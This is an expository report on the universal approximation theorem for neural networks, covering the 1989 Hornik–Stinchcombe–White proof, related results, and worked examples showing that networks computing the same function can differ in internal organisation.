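# The universal approximation theorem and why representability says little about internal organisation

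## What does a network compute, and what is its internal organisation?

The universal approximation theorem is a result about artificial neural networks, the adjustable functions behind most current artificial intelligence. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate virtually any function as closely as desired, provided it has enough hidden units. The theorem establishes that at least one setting of the network achieves this. It does not establish whether training will find that setting or how the trained network works inside.

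### Units, layers and training

A feedforward network turns a list of numbers, the inputs, into another list, the outputs, in stages. Its smallest part is the unit, or neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define as a function of the form

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b).

The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through a fixed activation function σ. The two activation functions that matter most below are the logistic function and the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. ReLU, max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line.

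Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer serve as the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the number that a hidden unit produces is its activity. The output layer usually just takes a weighted sum and adds a bias. A network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output therefore has the form

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_nσ(w_n·x + b_n) + c,

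which for d inputs comes to n(d + 2) + 1 adjustable numbers. People often call all of them "weights", biases included.

The activation function must be nonlinear, because layers without a nonlinearity collapse into one, however many there are. Zhao (2026) shows this for two layers in *From Approximation to Emergence*: W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂). ReLU units avoid the collapse because each adds a hinge. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) starts from the fact that every ReLU network computes a continuous function with finitely many linear pieces, and that some ReLU network computes any given function of that kind exactly. A finite network of logistic units computes a function without corners, so it can only approximate a function that has one.

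Training sets the weights. It needs examples, pairs of an input xᵢ and a desired output yᵢ, and a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A common choice is the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

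new weight = old weight − η × (derivative of the loss with respect to that weight),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the derivatives efficiently. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, follows this process in separate spaces: the weights trace a path through parameter space, and the function that the network computes traces another through the space of functions. No step of the procedure assigns a job to any hidden unit. The loss depends on the outputs alone, so two networks with the same outputs on the training data have the same loss, whatever goes on in their hidden layers.

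### Two networks for the absolute value

The absolute value |x| is about the simplest function on which this can be seen. *On the space-time expressivity of ResNets* (2019) gives the obvious way to build it from two ReLU units. Call that network A, and put beside it a less obvious network B:

A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

B(x) = 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

Both have one input, two hidden units and one output.

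| x | A: ReLU(x) | A: ReLU(−x) | A: output | B: ReLU(x) | B: ReLU(x + 1) | B: output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A and B give the same output for every input in [−1, 1], not only the five chosen points, which makes them functionally equivalent on that domain. When x is at least −1, x + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1 and B reduces to 2ReLU(x) − x. That is x for positive inputs and −x for negative ones. The networks also agree for every x above 1, but they differ below −1. At x = −2, A gives 2, while both of B's hidden units are at zero and only the output bias is left, so B gives 1. No test inside [−1, 1] would reveal this difference.

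Only A has one unit for each side of the symmetry. Flipping the sign of the input swaps the activities of A's two units, and the output doesn't change because both have output weight 1. B's units don't swap activities in this way. Its second unit carries the whole input, shifted by one, and its first unit corrects the result on the positive side. B's output is symmetric only because one output weight is exactly −2 times the other.

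The difference shows when the networks are trained further. Suppose the desired value at x = 0.5 is now 0.6, and we take one step of gradient descent on the output weights alone, with squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. In A, the weight on ReLU(x) goes from 1 to 1.01. The other unit is at zero for this input, so its weight doesn't change, and A still gives 0.5 at x = −0.5. In B, both units are active. Their output weights go from 2 to 2.01 and from −1 to −0.97, and the output at x = −0.5 rises to 0.515, although no example called for a change there. A isn't better for every purpose, because if the new target were symmetric, it would have to learn the change separately on each side.

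### Four levels of description

A question about "what the network does" can have four different objects.

A network's input-output function maps every input to the network's output, regardless of how the network computes it. A and B have the same input-output function on [−1, 1] but not on the whole real line.

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each network here has seven. A has input weights 1 and −1, output weights 1 and 1, and biases of 0. B has input weights 1 and 1, hidden biases 0 and 1, output weights 2 and −1, and an output bias of 1. *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok, 2020) defines a network as its list of weights and biases, and calls the function it computes its "realization". The distinction is needed because many lists can share one realization. For example, swapping the order of A's two units gives a new list but the same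 function. For the same reason, Petersen and Zech warn that a function alone does not determine the architecture or weights of the network that computes it.

The hidden representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in the hidden units. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write it as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, as in the hidden-activity columns of the table. To compare two such matrices, we have to decide which differences to ignore, and the choice matters even in the toy example. On [−1, 1], if A's activities are p and n, then B's are p and p − n + 1. A similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear map and every shift would therefore score the two hidden representations as identical. A measure that ignores only reorderings and rotations would score them as different, because in A the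 representations of −0.5 and 0.5 are both at distance 0.5 from the representation of 0, while in B the distances are 0.5 and about 0.71. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for networks with one hidden layer and no activation function, where the weights and the hidden representation can change continuously while the output stays fixed.

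The algorithm or circuit comes last. A's algorithm splits the input by sign and adds the two magnitudes, while B's doubles the positive part and subtracts the input. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph of the network responsible for a given task. If the task is to return the right answer for inputs between 0 and 1, A needs only one hidden unit. B needs both, because either one alone, with the output bias, gives wrong answers.

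Algorithms and circuits both belong to this level, but they are different things. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds on an earlier finding by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithmic interpretations and one algorithm can run on many circuits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that reproduce a model's outputs from those whose intermediate steps also match its activations, and requiring the second kind narrows the choice of interpretation. "Split by sign and add" predicts every output of B on [−1, 1] but fails this stricter standard, because it predicts that one hidden unit is at zero when x = 0.5, while B's hidden units have activities of 0.5 and 1.5.

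This division resembles David Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical implementation. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. The fit is loose, and Ku and colleagues place circuits under implementation, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for the matrix multiplications and the hardware, and discuss a network's computations at the levels above. Treating the hidden representation separately from the algorithm is convenient because anyone with access to the network can record the representation without knowing anything about the algorithm.

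"Internal organisation" covers how a network divides its computation into parts, what each part encodes and how the network reuses them. It therefore involves the weights, the hidden representation and the circuits together, and the input-output function does not determine it.

### Two meanings of "represent"

Mathematicians use "represent" for the relation between a network and the function it computes. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016), for instance, refers to the function "computed or represented by" a network. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers use the word for the relation between activity inside the network and something in the input or the world, such as an edge in an image. A network can represent |x| in the first sense without any hidden unit representing the sign of x in the second.

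The word "represent" has several meanings even within the study of hidden activity. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort its uses into three levels. On the most permissive, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. A stricter use requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could use. The strictest requires that later stages actually use it. If network A had a third hidden unit, ReLU(x + 5), with output weight zero, that unit's activity would track x perfectly on [−1, 1], in the simplest possible format, but have no effect on the output. It would represent x on the first two levels but not the third. "Feature" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the activity or what the activity is about, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes using the philosophers'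 terms vehicle and content.

In the rest of this report, we say that a network computes a function and that its hidden activity encodes features. A function is representable if some setting of the weights computes it, exactly or to any chosen accuracy. A feature is the content that is encoded, and "encodes" means only that the activity carries that information. The claim that the network also uses the information needs separate evidence.

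### Three questions

Writing down A is enough to show that a network can represent |x|. The 1989 theorem shows that networks can approximate a very large class of functions. Halverson points out that universal approximation leaves open how many units a given accuracy requires and how to find the right weights.

Training may not find a function that the network can represent. Suppose we use gradient descent to train a network with two hidden ReLU units on many examples of |x| from [−1, 1], and both units start with input weight 1 and bias −2. Neither unit is ever active on the training data, so the derivatives for their weights are all zero and only the output bias changes. If the inputs are spread evenly, the network settles at the constant 0.5 with a mean squared error of 1/12, although A and B have the same architecture and an error of zero. Zhao divides the question of what training finds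 into whether an algorithm can locate good weights and whether the resulting network predicts well on new data.

The loss on these examples does not determine whether training produces A or B. The loss and its gradient are zero for both, so training that reached either would stay there. The result depends on other factors, such as the random starting point or a penalty on large weights. Such a penalty would favour A over B, since the squares of the weights (excluding biases) sum to 4 in A and 7 in B. Networks trained in practice can also solve the same task with different internal organisation. In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but they differed in how many hidden units carried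 the answer. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two networks that draw the same image of a skull but whose hidden representations have almost nothing in common.

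## What did Hornik, Stinchcombe and White prove in 1989?

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks without a trained hidden layer. The simplest such network can represent only a narrow class of functions. With one input x, it outputs 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output changes only at x = −b/w. It can't compute whether |x| is below 0.5, because that would require the output to change twice. Minsky and Papert left open whether networks with hidden layers would do better, and according to Hornik and colleagues, researchers began studying the question seriously only in the late 1980s.

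David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had proposed backpropagation as a method for training multilayer networks in 1986, and applications soon followed, including NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text. But Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, remarked that there had been little theoretical work on what these networks could compute. Hornik and colleagues asked whether the networks' successes reflected a general capability or were "merely flukes, resulting from selective reporting and a fortuitous choice of problems".

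### Kolmogorov's theorem

Advocates of neural networks already had a theorem to cite. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, is exactly equal to a sum of 2n + 1 terms,

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_q g_q(φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(x_n)),

in which every g and every φ is a continuous function of one variable. The inner functions φ are the same for every f, and only the outer functions g depend on it. George Lorentz later showed that a single g can serve in all the terms. In 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out that the formula has the shape of a feedforward network. On this reading, five units that compute g are enough for any continuous function of two inputs.

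Hornik and colleagues thought that Kolmogorov's theorem had little to do with practice. Someone who trains a network chooses the activation function in advance, such as the logistic function, and adds hidden units until the accuracy is good enough. In Kolmogorov's formula the number of units has a fixed limit, while g is unknown and different for each f. Because g must capture all the difficulty of f, the formula only helps someone who already knows g. They concluded that the theorem "does not and cannot explain the successes achieved in applications". Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, also noted that the formula needs different nonlinear functions, and added that an exact representation can't be expected when all units share one activation function. Funahashi made the same objection about the activation functions, but used the theorem in a separate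 proof for networks with two hidden layers.

Other results came closer to practice. Yann LeCun, and independently Alan Lapedes and Robert Farber, had shown that two hidden layers of ordinary units give adequate approximations. Irie and Miyake had used only one hidden layer, but it contained a continuum of units. Ronald Gallant and White had shown that a finite hidden layer could reproduce any Fourier series, but only with a specially designed activation function. Nobody had yet covered the case practitioners cared about, a single finite hidden layer with whatever squashing function they used.

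### The theorem

Hornik and colleagues consider networks with r inputs, one hidden layer and one output, and write A(x) = w·x + b for the affine function inside a hidden unit. For an activation function Ψ, the class Σʳ(Ψ) contains every finite sum

f(x) = β₁Ψ(A₁(x)) + β₂Ψ(A₂(x)) + … + β_qΨ(A_q(x)),

with any number q of hidden units, any output weights β and any affine functions A. There is no output bias, but a unit whose input weights are all zero has constant activity and can take its place.

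A function Ψ is a squashing function if it never decreases, tends to 0 as its argument goes to −∞, and tends to 1 as its argument goes to +∞. The logistic function qualifies, and so does a threshold function that jumps from 0 to 1, since the definition does not require continuity.

There are two classes of functions to approximate. Cʳ contains the continuous functions of r real variables. Mʳ contains the Borel measurable functions, which may have jumps. According to the paper, Mʳ includes "virtually all functions relevant in applications".

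The main result, Theorem 2.4, is that for any squashing function Ψ, any number of inputs r and any probability measure μ on the inputs, Σʳ(Ψ) is uniformly dense on compacta in Cʳ and ρ_μ-dense in Mʳ. The measure μ specifies how often each kind of input occurs.

"Uniformly dense on compacta" means that for any continuous function g, any closed and bounded set K of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network f in Σʳ(Ψ) satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| < ε at every point x of K. The network may depend on K and ε, and its outputs outside K can be anything. A finite network of squashing units has bounded output, so it cannot stay close to |x| on the whole real line.

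The other half of the theorem uses a weaker notion of closeness. The distance ρ_μ(f, g) is the smallest ε (strictly, the infimum) for which f and g differ by more than ε with probability less than ε. Convergence in this distance is called convergence in probability.

Two functions can differ greatly on rare inputs and still count as close in this sense. Suppose f and g differ by a million on one input in a thousand and agree on the rest. Then ρ_μ(f, g) is 0.001, although the mean squared difference is a billion. The distance also depends on how probable each input is under μ. Networks A and B from the previous section agree on [−1, 1] and differ by 1 at x = −2. The distance between them is zero if all inputs lie in [−1, 1], but 0.01 if one input in a hundred is −2 and the rest lie in that interval.

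Some weakening is unavoidable for functions with jumps. A network of logistic units is continuous, so if the target jumps from 0 to 1, the network must be wrong by about a half or more somewhere near the jump. Cybenko discusses this for classification, where the target is the number of the input's category. He proves that a network can make the total measure of misclassified inputs as small as desired but, as he points out, the theorem does not determine where they are. For a single closed region, he also shows that a network can err only on points just outside the boundary.

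Several corollaries strengthen the result for particular cases. If all inputs lie in a compact set, some network also has a mean squared error as small as desired, for any target whose mean square is finite. Such a network avoids rare but enormous errors, because they would raise that average. If only finitely many inputs occur, some network is within ε of the target on all of them. This covers every Boolean function. A separate theorem shows that a network with n hidden units can fit n points exactly.

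### The proof

The idea of the proof is to build cosines out of squashing functions, because sums of cosines can approximate any continuous function.

The proof starts from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which concerns families of continuous functions on a compact set K. Suppose that adding or multiplying two members of a family, or multiplying one by a constant, always gives another member. Suppose also that for any two different points in K, some member takes different values at them, and that at every point some member is nonzero. Then the family contains functions arbitrarily close to any given continuous function on K.

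Σʳ(Ψ) usually fails the condition on multiplication. For example, the product of two logistic units is generally not a finite sum of logistic units. Hornik and colleagues therefore begin with a larger class of networks, in which the output is a sum of products of hidden units. This class meets all the conditions when the activation function is the cosine. For any two different points x and y, there is an affine function A with A(x) = 0 and A(y) = π, so cos(A) is 1 at x and −1 at y. The constant cos(0) = 1 is nonzero everywhere. Sums of products of cosines are therefore uniformly dense on compacta.

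The products then disappear, thanks to the identity

cos a · cos b = ½[cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)].

The identity cos a cos b = ½[cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)] turns a product of two cosines into a sum. If a and b are affine functions of x, so are a + b and a − b, so repeating the step turns any product of such cosines into a sum. The number of terms doubles with each extra factor, so a product of ten cosines becomes a sum of 512.

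Next come the cosines themselves, for which the authors use Gallant and White's activation function, the cosine squasher. It is a single rising half-wave with flat ends: C(z) is 0 below −π/2, (1 + sin z)/2 between −π/2 and π/2, and 1 above. Two copies make one full period of a cosine:

cos x = 2C(x + π/2) − 2C(x − π/2) − 1 for x in [−π, π].

The first copy raises the sum from −1 to 1 between −π and 0, and the second lowers it back to −1 between 0 and π. Outside [−π, π], the sum of these two copies stays at −1 while the cosine keeps oscillating. Each further half-period needs one more copy, but K is bounded, so finitely many copies are enough to match the cosine on K.

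The remaining step is to replace the cosine squasher C with an arbitrary squashing function Ψ, which Hornik, Stinchcombe and White do by building a staircase that approximates C. They divide the climb of C from 0 to 1 into Q equal steps and use Q − 1 units, each with output weight 1/Q. They choose each unit's input weight and bias so that Ψ is almost 0 at the start of its step and almost 1 at the end. At any point, the units for earlier steps are almost 1, those for later steps are almost 0, and at most one is in between. With Q = 100, the staircase stays within about 0.02 of C along the whole line. The construction uses only the facts that Ψ does not decrease and that it approaches 0 and 1, so the theorem holds for discontinuous squashing functions too.

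Each of these replacements puts one affine function inside another, and the result is again affine, so the finished network still has only one hidden layer. Because the sum of cosines is finite, making every staircase fine enough keeps the total error below ε.

The extension to measurable functions needs two more facts. For any measurable function g, there is a continuous function close to it in the distance ρ_μ. For any μ, there is also a compact set K that contains all but a tiny fraction of the probability. A network close to the continuous function on K is therefore close to g in ρ_μ, whatever its values outside K.

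For |x| on [−π, π], this recipe needs a Fourier series with 32 cosines to come within 0.01 everywhere. Building these cosines from cosine squashers takes 2,048 hidden units and a constant, and with logistic units, each of the 2,048 becomes a staircase of logistic units. Network A needs only two ReLU units. Far smaller logistic networks would also work, but Hornik, Stinchcombe and White wanted a proof that covered every target at once and had no reason to minimise the number of units. The hidden units in their construction encode slices of waves, whatever the target function.

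### Several outputs and more layers

Two corollaries extend Theorem 2.4 to the networks that people build in practice. For a network with several outputs, one can approximate each output separately and put all the hidden units in one layer. Universality for vector-valued functions therefore follows from the single-output case, and no hidden unit has to contribute to more than one output.

The corollary for deeper networks holds for any number of hidden layers. The proof feeds the output of a network that approximates the target into a second network that returns its input approximately unchanged, so the combined network still approximates the target. Funahashi called the corresponding construction in his own paper trivial, so he gave the separate proof for two hidden layers mentioned above. He also asked whether deeper networks might achieve the same accuracy with fewer units or connections.

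### What the authors concluded

Hornik and colleagues concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that is not a deterministic function of the input. The reasoning is sound, because if the target is a function of the input, a good network exists, and a bad result means that the network was too small or that training ended at the wrong weights. But "inadequate learning" then includes many different problems, such as a shortage of examples, a search for weights that gets stuck, and a network that does well on the inputs it was trained on but badly on others.

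Hornik, Stinchcombe and White also concluded that the successes of the 1980s reflected universal approximation rather than luck. This is harder to accept, because although success required good weights to exist, their existence does not explain why training found them. The three had dismissed Kolmogorov's theorem as an explanation of practice, while granting that it was important as a possibility theorem. Their own theorem is also a possibility theorem, though it fits practice much better because it uses a fixed activation function and a growing number of units.

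They left for further research how fast the error falls as units are added and how the number of units required grows with the number of inputs. On learning, they pointed to White's results on networks that grow with the amount of data. Cybenko suspected "quite strongly" that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a more favourable rate for one class of functions, with a squared error of order 1/n for n units.

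### Other routes to the same result

Researchers proved universal approximation in three very different ways at nearly the same time. Funahashi submitted his paper in May 1988, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White theirs in September, and Cybenko his in October. Hornik and colleagues described Cybenko's work as independent and added a note regretting that they had learned of Funahashi's too late.

Funahashi started from Irie and Miyake's formula, which writes a function as an integral over infinitely many hidden units, one for every combination of weights and bias. The formula requires an activation function with finite area under its graph, but the area under a sigmoid is infinite because the sigmoid levels off at 1. Funahashi therefore subtracted one shifted copy of the sigmoid from another, which leaves a bump with finite area. He then cut the integral off at some large weight and replaced it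 with a finite sum over a regular grid, so the hidden units of the resulting network sit at evenly spaced points in the space of weights. The target function determines the output weights, through its Fourier transform, and how large and fine the grid has to be.

Cybenko's proof produces no network at all. He assumed that the networks fail to approximate some continuous function on the unit cube and derived a contradiction. By two standard theorems of functional analysis, the Hahn–Banach theorem and the Riesz representation theorem, such a failure would imply that there is a nonzero signed measure, an assignment of positive and negative weight to regions of the cube, against which every possible hidden unit integrates to exactly zero:

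∫ σ(y·x + θ) dμ(x) = 0 for all weights y and biases θ.

Here μ is the signed measure and is unrelated to how often inputs occur. Cybenko called σ "discriminatory" if only the zero measure satisfies this equation, and showed that every continuous sigmoidal function is discriminatory. As the input weights grow without limit, the sigmoid approaches a step, so a measure that satisfies the equation must assign zero to every half-space. Steps can be combined to approximate any bounded function of y·x, including sines and cosines, so the Fourier transform of the measure is zero, and therefore so is the measure. Cybenko's definition of a sigmoidal function requires only the limits 0 and 1, so the function may go up and down in between. His main theorem, unlike Theorem 2.4, also requires continuity.

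### Which activation functions work

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that the activation function does not have to be a squashing function. He used Cybenko's method to prove that every bounded, nonconstant activation function is discriminatory. If the activation function is also continuous, the networks can approximate any continuous function uniformly on compact sets, as closely as desired. With smooth activation functions, they can approximate a function together with its derivatives, which matters in robotics, for example, where movements have to be smooth. Hornik concluded that networks can be universal approximators because of their multilayer architecture, not the choice of activation function. He added that this does not make all activation functions equally good for learning.

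ReLU is unbounded, so Hornik's theorem does not apply to it directly. However, subtracting a shifted ReLU unit from an unshifted one produces a squashing function, a method Berzal (2026) also uses in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*. The result, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), is 0 for negative z, rises in a straight line to 1 and stays there. Any network of these squashing units is a ReLU network with twice as many units.

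Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved that networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function uniformly on compact sets, as closely as desired, if and only if no polynomial equals the activation function almost everywhere. They assume that the activation function is bounded on every finite interval and that the closure of its set of discontinuities has measure zero.

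Polynomial activation functions fail because they limit the degree of the functions a network can compute. If σ(z) = z², every hidden unit computes a polynomial of degree at most two in the inputs, and any weighted sum of these also has degree at most two. With one input, the network can only compute functions of the form ax² + bx + c. The best such approximation to |x| on [−1, 1] is x² + 1/8, which has a maximum error of 1/8, and adding more hidden units cannot reduce that error.

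The proof of the other direction starts with a smooth activation function σ and one input. The difference [σ((w + h)x + θ) − σ(wx + θ)]/h is a network with two hidden units, and as h shrinks it approaches the derivative with respect to w, which is xσ′(wx + θ). Repeating this k times and setting w = 0 gives x^k multiplied by the kth derivative of σ at θ. If σ is not a polynomial, then for every k that derivative is nonzero at some θ. Networks can therefore come arbitrarily close to every power of x, hence to every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem of 1885 to every continuous function. Leshno and colleagues extend the proof to activation functions that aren't smooth by averaging over shifted copies, and to several inputs by using the known result that sums of functions of the form f(a·x) are dense.

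One such network, with θ = 1 and h = 0.1, approximates x² using three logistic units with inputs 1 + 0.1x, 1 and 1 − 0.1x. Their output weights are about −1,100, 2,200 and −1,100, and at x = 1 the network gives 0.999. The units' activities differ by only a few hundredths, and the output is a sum of large terms that almost cancel. Reducing h improves the approximation but makes the output weights grow in proportion to 1/h².

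Biases are essential too. Leshno and colleagues give the example of σ(z) = sin z. Without biases, every unit sin(wx) is an odd function, one that changes sign when x does, so no sum of them can approximate cos x on [−1, 1]. With a bias of π/2, a single unit can represent it exactly, because sin(x + π/2) = cos x.

These are the five papers' conditions for uniform approximation with one hidden layer on compact sets (the unit cube in Cybenko's case).

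| Work | Activation function | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funahashi | continuous, bounded, increasing, nonconstant | Fourier integral replaced by a finite sum |
| Hornik and colleagues | any squashing function, continuous or not | Stone–Weierstrass theorem and cosines |
| Cybenko | continuous with limits 0 and 1, monotone or not | Hahn–Banach theorem |
| Hornik | continuous, bounded, nonconstant | Hahn–Banach theorem |
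| Leshno and colleagues | locally bounded, few discontinuities, not a polynomial (also necessary) | derivatives and Weierstrass's theorem |

### Universality is common

These proofs depend on older approximation schemes. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White show that networks can approximate sums of cosines, and Leshno and colleagues show that they can approximate polynomials. Both are dense in the continuous functions on a compact set, so universality does not set neural networks apart from methods that mathematicians had used for a century.

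Girosi and Poggio (1989) pressed this point within months in *Networks and the Best Approximation Property*. They wrote that there is "nothing special about sigmoids" and that density is not very useful for telling approximation schemes apart, because so many have it. They proposed a stricter test, which requires that for a fixed number of units, some network always comes closest to the target. Logistic networks fail this test. For example, two logistic units can come as close as desired to the bell-shaped function 1/(2 + 2cosh x), the derivative of the logistic function, by the same difference trick as above, but no finite number of them equals it. Every network can therefore be improved on, and in this construction the output weights grow without limit as the error shrinks. Polynomials of a fixed degree pass the test, as does any weighted sum of a fixed set of functions. Girosi and Poggio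 had not explored what this means in practice, and a user who needs an error below 0.01 may not care that no network is the best. Their argument against density as a mark of quality does not depend on the stricter test.

Mathematicians have since proved universality for many other architectures, including networks of fixed width that grow in depth. The most general version so far may be in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026). It covers deep feedforward models whose nonlinear operations may take several inputs, such as the attention operation in today's language models. Subject to technical conditions, which exclude functions that oscillate forever, a family of these models is universal if and only if it contains at least one operation that is not affine. Polynomials are no longer an exception, because stacking layers raises the degree.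 For example, applying z² twice gives z⁴. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that approximation power is a baseline that nearly all architectures share, and that comparisons between them should look at properties such as inductive bias, stability and how well they train.

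## What kinds of network satisfy the theorem?

The 1989 theorem constrains only a network's outputs, so the cosine waves in the original proof are one way to satisfy it. Mathematicians have found several other constructions, and their hidden layers have very little in common.

Parity on ten inputs is a small task that makes these kinds of network easier to compare. Each input is 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. There are 1,024 possible combinations of inputs.

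### Lookup tables

The most direct way to approximate a function is to divide the inputs into cells and store one value per cell. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and the target's value never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. Dividing each axis into ten intervals of width 0.1 puts every point within 0.05 of its cell's centre along each axis, so storing the target's value at each centre keeps the error to at most 0.05. This requires 10 cells for one input, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten. Halving the error doubles the number of intervals along each axis, which multiplies the total number of cells by 1,024 for ten inputs.

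With one input, a single layer of threshold units can store the table. For |x| on [−1, 1] there are 20 cells, and the stored values fall from 0.95 to 0.05 and rise back to 0.95. An output bias of 0.95 supplies the first value. Each threshold unit switches on at a boundary between two cells, and its output weight is the difference between their values: −0.1 at the nine boundaries below zero and 0.1 at the nine above. The boundary at zero needs no unit because the values on either side are equal. So the network has 18 hidden units, and none of them indicates the sign of x, which network A in the first section was built on.

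With more inputs, a second hidden layer makes the construction simple. For ten inputs, 90 units in the first layer test which side of each boundary the input is on. The second layer has one unit for each of the 10¹⁰ cells, which switches on when the input passes all the tests for that cell. The output weights store the target's approximate value in each cell. Zhao calls this kind of construction "essentially a lookup table". Zhao argues that the exponential count comes from continuity rather than from the proof, because a continuous target can vary independently in a great many small regions.

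On a digital computer, a table can even be exact. In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) proved that a ReLU network can reproduce any function from finite-precision numbers to finite-precision numbers, by placing a spike at every input the computer can represent. A single 16-bit input takes 65,535 spikes, and two take about 4.3 billion. Every function uses the same spikes with different output weights. They call the number of parameters needed for the worst functions "wildly infeasible".

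If only n inputs matter, no grid is needed. Hornik and colleagues show in their Theorem 2.5 that n hidden units can fit any n points. Their proof starts with points on a line, x₁ < x₂ < … < x_n, and target values g(x₁), …, g(x_n). The first unit always has activity 1, and its output weight is g(x₁). Each later unit rises from 0 to 1 between one point and the next, and its output weight is the difference between the two target values, so the weighted sum is correct at every point. For points with several coordinates, they choose a direction p for which the projections p·x₁, …, p·x_n are all different. Almost any direction works. The projections order the points along a line, so the first half of the proof applies.

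For parity, one suitable direction is p = (1, 2, 4, …, 512), which reads the ten inputs as a binary number from 0 to 1,023. The correct output changes 682 times as this number increases, so the network needs 682 threshold units. Each unit encodes whether the number has passed a certain value, which has little to do with parity.

The direction (1, 1, …, 1) doesn't meet the condition in the proof, because many inputs have the same projection. It still works for parity, since the projection is the number of ones, and inputs with the same number of ones have the same correct output. Ten threshold units are enough, one at each boundary from 0.5 to 9.5, with output weights that alternate between 1 and −1. Both networks have a single layer of threshold units and give the same output on all 1,024 inputs, but the second one counts the ones. They can differ on other inputs. For example, if the input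 with weight 512 is 0.25 and the rest are 0, the binary network outputs 1 and the counting network outputs 0.

Theorem 2.5 makes no assumption about how the n target values relate to each other. If we replaced the 1,024 correct answers with coin tosses, the binary construction would fit them just as exactly, while the counting network would fail. (The philosopher Ned Block used a giant table of answers to argue that behaviour alone does not establish intelligence.)

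### Hidden layers that are never trained

The spikes of Kratsios and colleagues don't depend on the target, and the hidden layer doesn't have to be designed at all. One can choose the input weights and biases at random, keep them fixed, and fit only the output weights. This is much easier than training the whole network, because the output is a weighted sum of fixed quantities and ordinary least squares finds the best weights. Researchers have used the method since around 1990 under names such as random features and extreme learning machines.

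1,024 logistic units with random weights are enough to represent parity. Fitting them means solving 1,024 linear equations for 1,024 output weights, and a solution exists with probability 1 if the random weights come from a continuous distribution such as the normal.

*On high probability of universal approximation in random basis expansions* (2026) has a short proof for continuous functions in general. By the theorem of Leshno and colleagues, some network with q hidden units is close to the target. A small change to a unit's weights and bias changes its activity only slightly, so each of the q units has a small neighbourhood of acceptable substitutes. If the random distribution reaches every part of weight space, a random unit has some chance of landing in each neighbourhood, and enough random units will very probably include a substitute for each of the q units. The random network then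 approximates the target if the substitutes have the output weights of the units they replace and every other unit has an output weight of zero.

The proof can require enormous layers. If q is 10 and a random unit has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in any given neighbourhood, it takes about 7 million random units to find all ten substitutes with 99% probability. Least squares does better in practice because it uses all the units together, but some targets remain impractical to approximate. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found random features can need exponentially many units, or exponentially large output weights, to approximate a single ReLU unit as the number of inputs grows. A network with a trainable hidden layer can represent the same function with one unit.

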